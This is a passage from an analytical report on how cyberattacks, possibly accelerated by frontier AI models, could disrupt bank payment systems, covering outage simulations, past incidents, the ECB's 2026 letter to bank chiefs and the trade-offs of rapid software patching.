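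The study also supports the ESRB's concern about smaller institutions. On 9% of days, attackers could have impaired at least one of the largest banks by disabling the right group of banks with less than $10 billion in assets each. Including banks with up to $50 billion raises that to 40% of days. Attackers would have needed to know which banks to choose, and disabling a whole group at once took a lot of work in 2018. AI agents may reduce that work, but to get confidential payment data they would still have to break into a bank that has it.

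An attack would do more harm during a market crisis. *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) repeats the exercise for the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and finds that an attack on one of the five banks in late February and early March 2020 would have had about 50% more impact than in the rest of the year. Banks were making more payments, a larger share of them went through the biggest banks, and many banks were waiting longer to pay. The danger fell sharply as the Federal Reserve pumped money into the system, which suggests that central banks can do a great deal about this kind of shortage.

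### What European researchers have found

The effect of an outage in the euro area also depends on when it starts. *A liquidity black hole* (Heijmans and van der Woerd, 2025) simulated outages with 2022 data from TARGET2, then the euro area's system for large payments. About a thousand banks used it to move roughly €2 trillion a day. If one of the largest banks failed at the start of the day, more than a hundred others could be waiting for several billion euros within 30 minutes. An outage that began at 9 a.m. could reach the highest of three risk levels by noon. One that began at 3 p.m. might reach only the middle level, because the bank would already have made most of its important payments.

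A large bank could wait thirty minutes before it had to report an outage. Heijmans and van der Woerd, who work at the Dutch central bank, propose an automatic alarm that goes off when a bank has sent no payments for an unusually long time for that hour of the day. It would detect a large bank's outage within about ten minutes. The payment system's operator could then call the bank, alert the market, arrange emergency loans or keep the system open longer. The researchers chose the risk levels themselves, based on missing payments, so the highest level does not mean that banks are about to collapse.

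The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, studied repos, which are short-term loans backed by securities. If any of the ten largest participants could not settle its trades, the others would be short of about €35 billion on average, according to Finadium's *ESMA repo cyber simulation shows €35bn impact on liquidity*. That would affect about 6% of repo borrowing on an average day.

Simulations in an IMF paper partly contradict the ESRB's third scenario, in which the state attacks the central payment and settlement systems. *Using Simulations for Cyber Stress Testing Exercises* (Khiaonarong, Korpinen and Islam, 2025) used Finnish data and found that banks ended the day shortest of cash when an attack hit a major bank, or several banks with the same provider. An attack on the central system did less harm because the system could queue payments and offset them against each other once it was running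 again. The three economists acknowledge that a longer attack could be worse, and a queue is of little use if the system stays down for a week. For a short attack, though, Vujčić's concern about shared providers seems better founded than the fear of an attack on the central system.

### Why past attacks did not become crises

Sceptics can point out that all these estimates describe hypothetical attacks, while real ones have ended much better. On 8 November 2023, a ransomware group broke into ICBC Financial Services, the American securities arm of China's largest bank, and disrupted the systems the firm used to clear trades in US government bonds. Finadium reports that the firm temporarily owed the bank BNY Mellon about $9 billion, far more than its net capital.

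The bond market continued to function. The parent bank quickly covered the missing payments, which it could easily afford because the American firm made up only 0.4% of its assets. The firm's computers were also separate from the parent's, so the attack could not easily spread between them. Containment succeeded, but it depended on the firm having a rich owner. The same attack on an independent firm might have left BNY Mellon waiting for its $9 billion.

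A longer attack provides better evidence. Kotidis and Schreft (2023), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, used confidential data on an attack that forced a technology provider to US banks offline for several days. They do not name the provider or give the date. By comparing the provider's customers with other banks, they could follow the damage in three rounds:

- **The provider's customers.** On the first day, these banks sent 46% less money than the other banks did, relative to normal. They had to switch to slower, more manual ways of paying.
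- **Banks waiting for their payments.** Some banks that did not use the provider ran short of cash. Smaller ones borrowed from the Federal Reserve, larger ones borrowed from other banks, and the very largest used their own reserves.
- **Banks further down the line.** The Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening, and the banks that had been waiting used the extra hours to catch up. This largely prevented a third round.

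On the worst day, the attack disrupted only 0.32% of all Fedwire payments. Without the backup methods, it would have disrupted 0.7%. The shortage spread much as Eisenbach and colleagues had assumed, but banks and the central bank stopped it. The main reason for caution is that the attack missed the largest American banks, which send their payments directly to Fedwire. Ten banks make about 60% of all Fedwire payments.

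A cyberattack may also be easier to contain than an ordinary banking crisis for more general reasons. In 2008 banks had lost money on bad loans, and overnight lending could not recover those losses. In the four-bank example nobody has lost anything, and the central bank can create the missing cash and get it back within days. A bank run may also be slower, because customers cannot withdraw money from a bank whose payments are down and so gain little by rushing. If necessary, the authorities can close all banks for a day or two and suspend the rules on how much cash banks must hold.

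Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major IT incidents in the first annual review under DORA, and about 10% were cyber incidents (Sikder, 2026, *EU's First DORA Review Finds One-Third of Financial ICT Incidents Spread*). None caused a financial crisis, which is also reassuring. But most attackers are not trying to cause one, so these several hundred cyber incidents are weak evidence of what would happen if a capable attacker did try.

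### What would have to fail

Each safeguard that worked in these cases has a limit:

| What contained the damage | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Emergency cash from a parent company or the central bank | The shortage grows larger than the collateral banks can offer |
| Backup ways to make payments | The attack disables them too, or staff have no authorisation to use them |
| Healthy banks with money to lend | The attack hits many banks, or the healthy ones hoard their cash |
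| Quick recovery | The attackers destroy or falsify the records and the backups |

Central banks lend against collateral such as government bonds. In the 2025 study, the cash shortage, averaged over 2020, grew from about $120 billion on the first day to $1.1 trillion on the fifth. Eisenbach and colleagues warn that the loans needed in a long outage could soon exceed what banks can borrow against their free collateral. A central bank could accept other assets, but it would have to decide within hours, perhaps without knowing whether the borrower's books were correct.

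A single attack can weaken several of the four safeguards at once. If attackers destroy a large bank's records, the bank takes longer to recover, and the delay increases the cash shortage. Other banks also have a reason to hold on to their money, because nobody can tell which of the bank's debts are real. If each safeguard failed in one attack out of ten, independently of the others, all four would fail in one attack out of 10,000. If the failure of one raised the chance of failure to one in two for each of the others, all four would fail in one attack out of 80. These odds are invented, but much of the disagreement between the sceptics and the ESRB is about how closely the failures are linked.

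The sceptics have the better evidence about short attacks on one firm or a medium-sized provider. No real case shows what would happen if attackers destroyed the data of a very large bank, or of many banks at once, and kept them offline for a week. The AI-assisted attacks on South Korean and Indian banks mostly took data and money, so they did not test the safeguards either. AI matters mainly because it could allow more groups to attempt such an attack, and to attack several targets at once.

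Stopping the disruption from spreading to other banks would still leave the attacked bank's own customers unable to make payments. In the four-bank example, the central bank's loans rescue B and C, but a company with an account at A still cannot pay its staff. Eisenbach and colleagues therefore suggest an emergency service that could make payments on behalf of a disabled bank, using a separate copy of its customer data. The service would need recent copies beyond the attackers' reach, and the bank would have to start making them long before an attack.

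## The ECB's letter to bank chiefs and the race to patch software

Backups and emergency payment services help only if banks set them up before an attack. From May 2026 the ECB's supervisors pressed banks to do this kind of work before criminals could easily get models as capable as Mythos.

### From the May meeting to the July letter

Frank Elderson was already urging banks in mid-May to install software updates faster, as Cygnus (2026) reports in *ECB warns banks to prepare for AI-driven cyberattack risks*. In the last week of May, the ECB met the banks it supervises to discuss frontier models and how to respond to them. US regulators had set no formal expectations by then, according to Pape (2026) in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*.

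Elderson explained the ECB's reasoning in a speech in Zurich on 3 June, *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* (Elderson, 2026). He argued that a bank can have plenty of capital and cash and still be unable to operate. After the 2023 attack on the American arm of China's ICBC, for instance, the bank reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick so it could meet its obligations.

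No cyberattack had threatened the survival of a major bank, and Elderson gave much of the credit to banks' years of preparation. But he expected the "price of admission" for attackers to fall, possibly by orders of magnitude. Models like Mythos can find flaws quickly and combine several minor ones into a serious attack. This undermines banks' usual practice of patching the most severe flaws first and leaving minor ones for later, which makes sense only if attackers can do little with the minor ones.

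Elderson also announced a letter to the banks' chief executives, which Claudia Buch, the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, sent five weeks later.

### What the plans must cover

In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), Buch gave significant institutions until 31 October to submit an action plan. Each plan must set out concrete measures, the money and staff for them, who is responsible and when they will be finished. Buch described the new models as a long-term shift that does not depend on any single tool, so preparing only for Mythos would not be enough.

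An annex lists six areas:

| Time frame | Area | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Short term | Exposed systems | List all equipment and software, and first protect whatever outsiders can reach over the internet |
| Short term | Patching | Scan for flaws in order of priority, and prepare for more frequent and larger batches of patches |
| Short term | Detection | Watch access logs and network traffic for signs of an intruder |
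| Short term | Management and suppliers | Check budgets and staffing, train employees, find out how quickly suppliers can patch |
| Longer term | Layers of defence | Divide the network into separate parts, replace systems that nobody supports any more |
| Longer term | Recovery | Rehearse very fast attacks, destroyed data and cloud failures, and share information with other banks |

Making the list of software is hard because banks depend on long chains of proprietary and open-source programs and outside suppliers, as the BIS points out. A flawed component may be inside a product whose name doesn't mention it.

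Buch advised banks to assume that attackers will get through their outer defences. This is right for zero-days, since a bank cannot install a patch that does not exist yet. It is therefore odd that recovery appears among the longer-term measures. By October supervisors seemed to feel more urgency. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, cite anonymous sources who said the ECB and the Bank of England were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, because they feared serious disruption could come sooner than they had expected. One source, a senior executive at a large European bank, worried about major damage within six months.

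In the annex, Buch wrote that banks could consider whether their lending policies reflect the new risks. If an attack shuts down a manufacturer for two months, the company may be unable to repay its loan, even if the bank's own defences are excellent.

According to *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026), the letter also went to the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. Their parent companies had been among the first to get Mythos, so the ECB was making the same demand of banks with very different tools. The plans were due by October 31 and the repairs can take longer, though Pape's headline gave that date as the deadline to "fix AI cyber gaps".

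### Old duties and some relief

Buch based her demand on DORA and added no new rules. DORA already requires a bank's board to approve a framework for managing IT risk, detecting threats and responding to incidents, as Linklaters (2026) explains. The regulation also prescribes terms for contracts with IT suppliers, and the bank remains fully accountable for services it outsources.

The actions in the annex are only "for consideration", so a bank may protect itself in other ways. But it would be harder for a bank to treat the plan itself as optional, because its ECB supervisors will discuss the plan with it and monitor its progress.

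DORA's detailed rules on patching require banks to scan the systems behind their critical functions for known flaws at least once a week, test patches, set their own deadlines for installing them and have a procedure for missed deadlines. The rules set no general deadline in hours or days.

A weekly scan is usually too slow if an exploit appears eight hours after a patch. If the patch comes out at a random time, the next scan falls within those eight hours in about one case in 21. Banks can scan more often and follow their suppliers' announcements. In July the ESAs suggested moving towards continuous scanning and warned that periodic checks such as annual penetration tests may no longer be enough. The threat-led tests that DORA requires of the most important firms normally take place every three years.

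In return for the extra work, the ECB postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. Buch also offered to consider changes to inspections case by case, and possibly to the deadlines for some earlier recommendations in less urgent areas. Banks still had to fix weaknesses in the areas the letter covers "without delay".

Postponing the questionnaire makes sense, because the people who would have filled it in are often those who have to improve the defences. But it also means the ECB has to judge whether banks' plans are realistic without its usual yearly data on their IT, which it won't get until February.

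### Why a patch starts a race

Anyone who has the old and new versions of a patched program can compare them to see what changed. Suppose the new version of a payment program rejects account numbers longer than 34 characters. The old version presumably accepted them, and something went wrong when it did. Attackers can learn from the comparison where to look for the flaw, which used to be a large part of the work, though they still have to write the exploit.

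Software makers cannot avoid this by keeping quiet about what they have fixed, because the change is visible in the program itself. For open-source software, the corrected code is public, sometimes before users receive an update they can install. Releasing hundreds of fixes together once gave some protection because few attackers had time to examine them all, but an AI model can examine them all.

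The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the ESRB as writing that human experts used to need "days or weeks" to craft an exploit, and that it now takes "minutes or hours". A bank may have longer than that, because once attackers have an exploit, they still have to find banks that run the program, reach it from outside and do something useful once they are in. The ESRB acknowledges that data on real-world use of frontier models are limited, though it finds the available evidence consistent. An interval of hours is therefore better treated as a prudent planning assumption than as a measured average.

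It would still be a drastic change. WannaCry struck in May 2017, about two months after Microsoft released the patch, so a bank that took three weeks to install it still finished about five weeks before the attack.

### One flaw at two speeds

The timeline below uses invented figures for one of the two hundred banks with the same payment program. The program's maker releases a patch at 9 a.m. on a Monday. Attackers have a working exploit by 5 p.m. that day, instead of after three weeks at the old speed.

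| Time after release | What the bank does | Old speed | New speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Finds the 40 servers that run the program | No exploit | No exploit |
| 8 hours | Begins testing on a copy of its payment system | No exploit | Exploit in circulation |
| 2 days | Finds that the patch blocks some valid payments, and asks the maker for help | No exploit | All 40 servers exposed |
| 5 days | Completes its tests with a corrected patch | No exploit | All 40 servers exposed |
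| 7 days | Patches half the servers | No exploit | 20 servers exposed |
| 10 days | Patches the rest | 11 days to spare | Exposed for 9 days and 16 hours in total |

The bank does the same work in both cases. At the old speed it finishes well ahead of the attackers, but at the new speed they have more than a week to break in before it finishes.

Even if the bank could finish everything within 24 hours, it would still be exposed for 16. To avoid exposure altogether, it has to act before the exploit arrives, for example by blocking outside access to the program while it tests the patch. Business customers would then have to send their payment orders another way for a few days, but the bank can tell them in advance and keep its other services running.

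### Why banks still test

In the example, testing showed that the original patch would have blocked valid payments. Installing it immediately on all 40 servers would have caused an outage. The sensible choice depends on how likely and how severe each kind of harm is.

Suppose a break-in would cost the bank €50 million, and testing the patch leaves the program exposed for nine extra days. Without tests, the patch has a 3% chance of causing a €5 million outage. The tests would always catch the fault.

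| System | Chance of a break-in per day | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of not testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment program open to the internet | 0.2% | €900,000 | €150,000 |
| Program deep inside the network | 0.01% | €45,000 | €150,000 |

The bank should patch the exposed program at once and test the patch for the internal one first. Patching at once becomes the better choice when the daily chance is above about one in 3,000. At the old speed, almost no attacker would have had an exploit during those nine days, so testing first would have been better for both programs. Buch's advice to start with systems that outsiders can reach follows the same logic. She also asked for change procedures that allow rapid fixes "while maintaining operational stability".

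The risk of an outage grows with the number of untested patches. If a bank installs 50 patches a year without testing, and each has a 3% chance of causing an outage, it has a 78% chance of at least one outage that year. Even if each decision to skip testing is right on its own, the bank will have to explain an outage to its customers in most years.

Patching quickly also creates a risk to the financial system that no single bank has reason to consider. When banks patch at different times, the first ones to install a faulty patch discover the problem, and the others can wait for a correction. If all two hundred install it on the same evening, their payments may all stop the next day. Staged releases would reduce this risk, and a bank can also patch a few of its own servers before the rest, both of which take hours rather than days.

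### What the 2024 stress test had shown

The ECB's 2024 cyber resilience stress test, held two years before Buch's letter, assessed how well 109 banks could recover from an attack. The scenario assumed that prevention had failed and that an attack had damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. All the banks answered questions and submitted documents. Supervisors examined 28 of them more thoroughly and also required them to carry out a recovery test.

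According to Elderson, the exercise confirmed that banks had arrangements for responding to and recovering from a severe attack, but some needed to improve them. By June 2026 they had dealt with almost three-quarters of the weaknesses the ECB had found.

That is good progress by the usual standards of bank IT, but more than a quarter of the weaknesses were still open nearly two years later, and some of these are probably the hardest to fix. The evidence for the other 81 banks came mainly from their own written accounts, and a bank with an excellent recovery manual can still find during a real incident that its backup takes three days to load.

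The test also assessed each bank separately, so it could not show whether dozens of banks could recover in the same week if they all needed help from the same few suppliers. Since 2023 the supervisors have rehearsed part of this problem in exercises on coordinating during a large attack, including an attack that might disable the computers of the ECB and the national authorities.

The ECB's incident figures are of little use for judging whether banks' defences have improved since then. The number of cyber incidents banks reported rose sharply until the end of 2024, but the reporting thresholds changed when DORA took effect, so later figures are not comparable.

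### What other authorities asked for

Britain acted before the ECB. On 15 May the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) told firms to plan for and reduce the risks from frontier models. They wrote in a joint statement that the models' cyber capabilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve" (quoted in Muvija M and Abdulla, 2026, *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*).

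In May that claim was debatable, because even the best model had failed some of its runs against the AI Security Institute's undefended network. It was more convincing about speed and cost, which the authorities also mentioned. The December results on Zero Energy have since strengthened the claim.

The British authorities encouraged firms to use automation and AI tools that can respond as fast as attackers act, and to keep track of suppliers and open-source software, according to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*. The FCA then reviewed how firms were responding. It warned that the models could expose weaknesses in firms' existing arrangements, according to Linklaters' *UK FCA tells firms to prepare for vulnerability wave*.

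In the EU, the ESAs followed on 31 July with a statement for the whole financial sector, including small banks and insurers that did not receive Buch's letter. Its annex gives examples but expressly adds no requirements. One of the more useful examples is extending automatic patching to backup and disaster recovery systems. A bank that restores an unpatched backup after an attack also restores the flaw, which the attacker may still be able to exploit.

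The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026) returned to the subject in November and found EU banks resilient despite rising cyber threats. Its recommendations largely repeat what Buch asked for in July.

| Authority | 2026 | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| UK Treasury, Bank of England and FCA | May | Told firms to plan for the risks and reduce them |
| ECB | July | Required a written plan from each significant institution by a fixed date |
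| ESAs | July | Gave all financial firms examples of measures, scaled to their size |
| US regulators | By October | Questioned banks about their use of advanced AI |
| EBA | November | Recommended faster containment, better recovery and more tests |

US regulators were looking at a somewhat different problem. Anand and colleagues report that three of them, including the Federal Reserve, asked banks whether they used Chinese technology, whether they used AI agents for defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank can answer those questions well and still take ten days to install a patch.

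The European and British authorities give much the same technical advice, which also fits the conclusion of *When machines attack*. They differ more in how firmly they ask banks to follow it. A supervisor can hold a bank to a dated plan, whereas a list of good examples mostly helps banks that already want to improve.

### Money, people and small banks

All this may require costly investment, people familiar with the regulators' thinking told Anand and colleagues. Elderson responded that banks are making good profits and should use them. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for euro area finance ministers, shows that banks are paying out around half of their profits as dividends or share buybacks. Most of them could therefore pay for better defences without lending less.

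Even with money to spend, however, banks cannot immediately find more people who understand a 30-year-old payment system. If every bank tries to hire the same specialists this winter, pay will rise faster than security improves. HSBC is instead reassigning its existing staff. EconoTimes' *HSBC Puts Nonmandatory System Changes on Hold for Cybersecurity Push* (2026) reports that the bank is suspending optional system changes and putting all available technology staff on cyberdefence until the end of the year.

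Fewer optional changes also mean fewer things that can go wrong while the bank is patching. But a freeze can only be temporary. It could delay the replacement of old systems, which is one of the measures that would do most to make the bank safer.

Small banks have a stronger complaint, because a bank with five IT staff has to test all the same patches as a bank with five hundred if both use the same payment program. Elderson conceded that small and medium-sized banks may struggle to afford what is needed, but called this "no reason for inaction". He was willing to simplify other rules for them, provided they still managed their risks prudently. The ESAs likewise expect measures to be proportionate to a firm's size and risks.

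Under proportionality, a small bank can reasonably hold fewer exercises and write a shorter plan, but it should not leave an internet-facing flaw open for longer, because attackers can use software to exploit the flaw whatever the bank's size. The practical solution for many small banks is a shared IT provider that tests a patch once and installs it for all of them, although they then depend on that provider.

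Better tools could save some of the labour. Linklaters reports that the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency planned to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how AI developers can give European organisations access to advanced models. Buch wanted banks to assess the benefits and risks thoroughly before using AI to look for flaws, and to keep people in charge. That is sound advice for software that may touch live payment systems, but the ECB's own study blames constraints like these for slowing defenders down.

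### When haste causes the outage

By November, some experts thought the rush to patch was causing outages. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. The experts warned that rushed patches can fail because they change core systems. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said companies' patching was causing "short-term disruption".

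The worry that rushed patching will cause outages is reasonable, because even a low failure rate produces many failures when the number of changes rises so fast. The month's largest outage, Microsoft's email failure, is a poor example of this because the defect behind it dated from July, not from a rushed November patch.

Banks also have fewer separate tests to run than there are flaws, since a supplier may fix hundreds of flaws in one update. This saves a bank work, but if one of the fixes stops payments, the bank may have to choose between installing the whole update and going without the hundreds of other fixes.

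Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports a similar warning from Andrew Bailey of the Financial Stability Board that faster patching could create new "operational and resilience challenges" if banks' procedures for change, testing and recovery do not adapt. The ESAs' answer is to automate the tests as well as the installation, decide in advance which patches qualify, and make sure the bank can return to the previous version if something goes wrong.

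The ability to undo a patch quickly is probably the most valuable of these. If a bank can undo a faulty patch in ten minutes, the outage in the earlier calculation might cost €100,000 instead of €5 million. The expected cost of not testing would then be €3,000, so patching even the internal program at once would make sense. However, undoing the patch also restores the original flaw, so the bank needs a temporary barrier until the software maker corrects the patch.

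Clancy reports that some people wanted "quick and dirty" answers from the authorities, and temporary barriers are also a sensible reading of that phrase. Switching off a function for a weekend is crude, but far less dangerous than changing a payment system without knowing the effects.

### The plans since October

On 9 November the ECB said it was assessing the plans to find areas for improvement and would share good practices with the industry. It gave no grades and did not disclose how many plans were late or inadequate. The good practices will not be binding. Elderson explained in June that a bank can comply fully with the law without following any of them.

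Walker reported deficiencies at 92% of banks, so supervisors should be suspicious of any plan that describes everything as satisfactory. By reading all the plans together, they could also find risks that no single bank can see. If 40 banks intend to call the same security company after an attack, or move to the same backup cloud, each plan may look sensible, but most of them may fail on the same day.

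Buch asked banks to review the measures they use to track these risks, including how often they install patches. Frequency alone could mislead her, because a bank that patches every Friday would look diligent but leave a flaw open for six days if the patch came out on a Saturday. It would be more useful to know how many hours pass between the release of an urgent patch and its installation on the last exposed server, and how many outages the bank causes while installing it.
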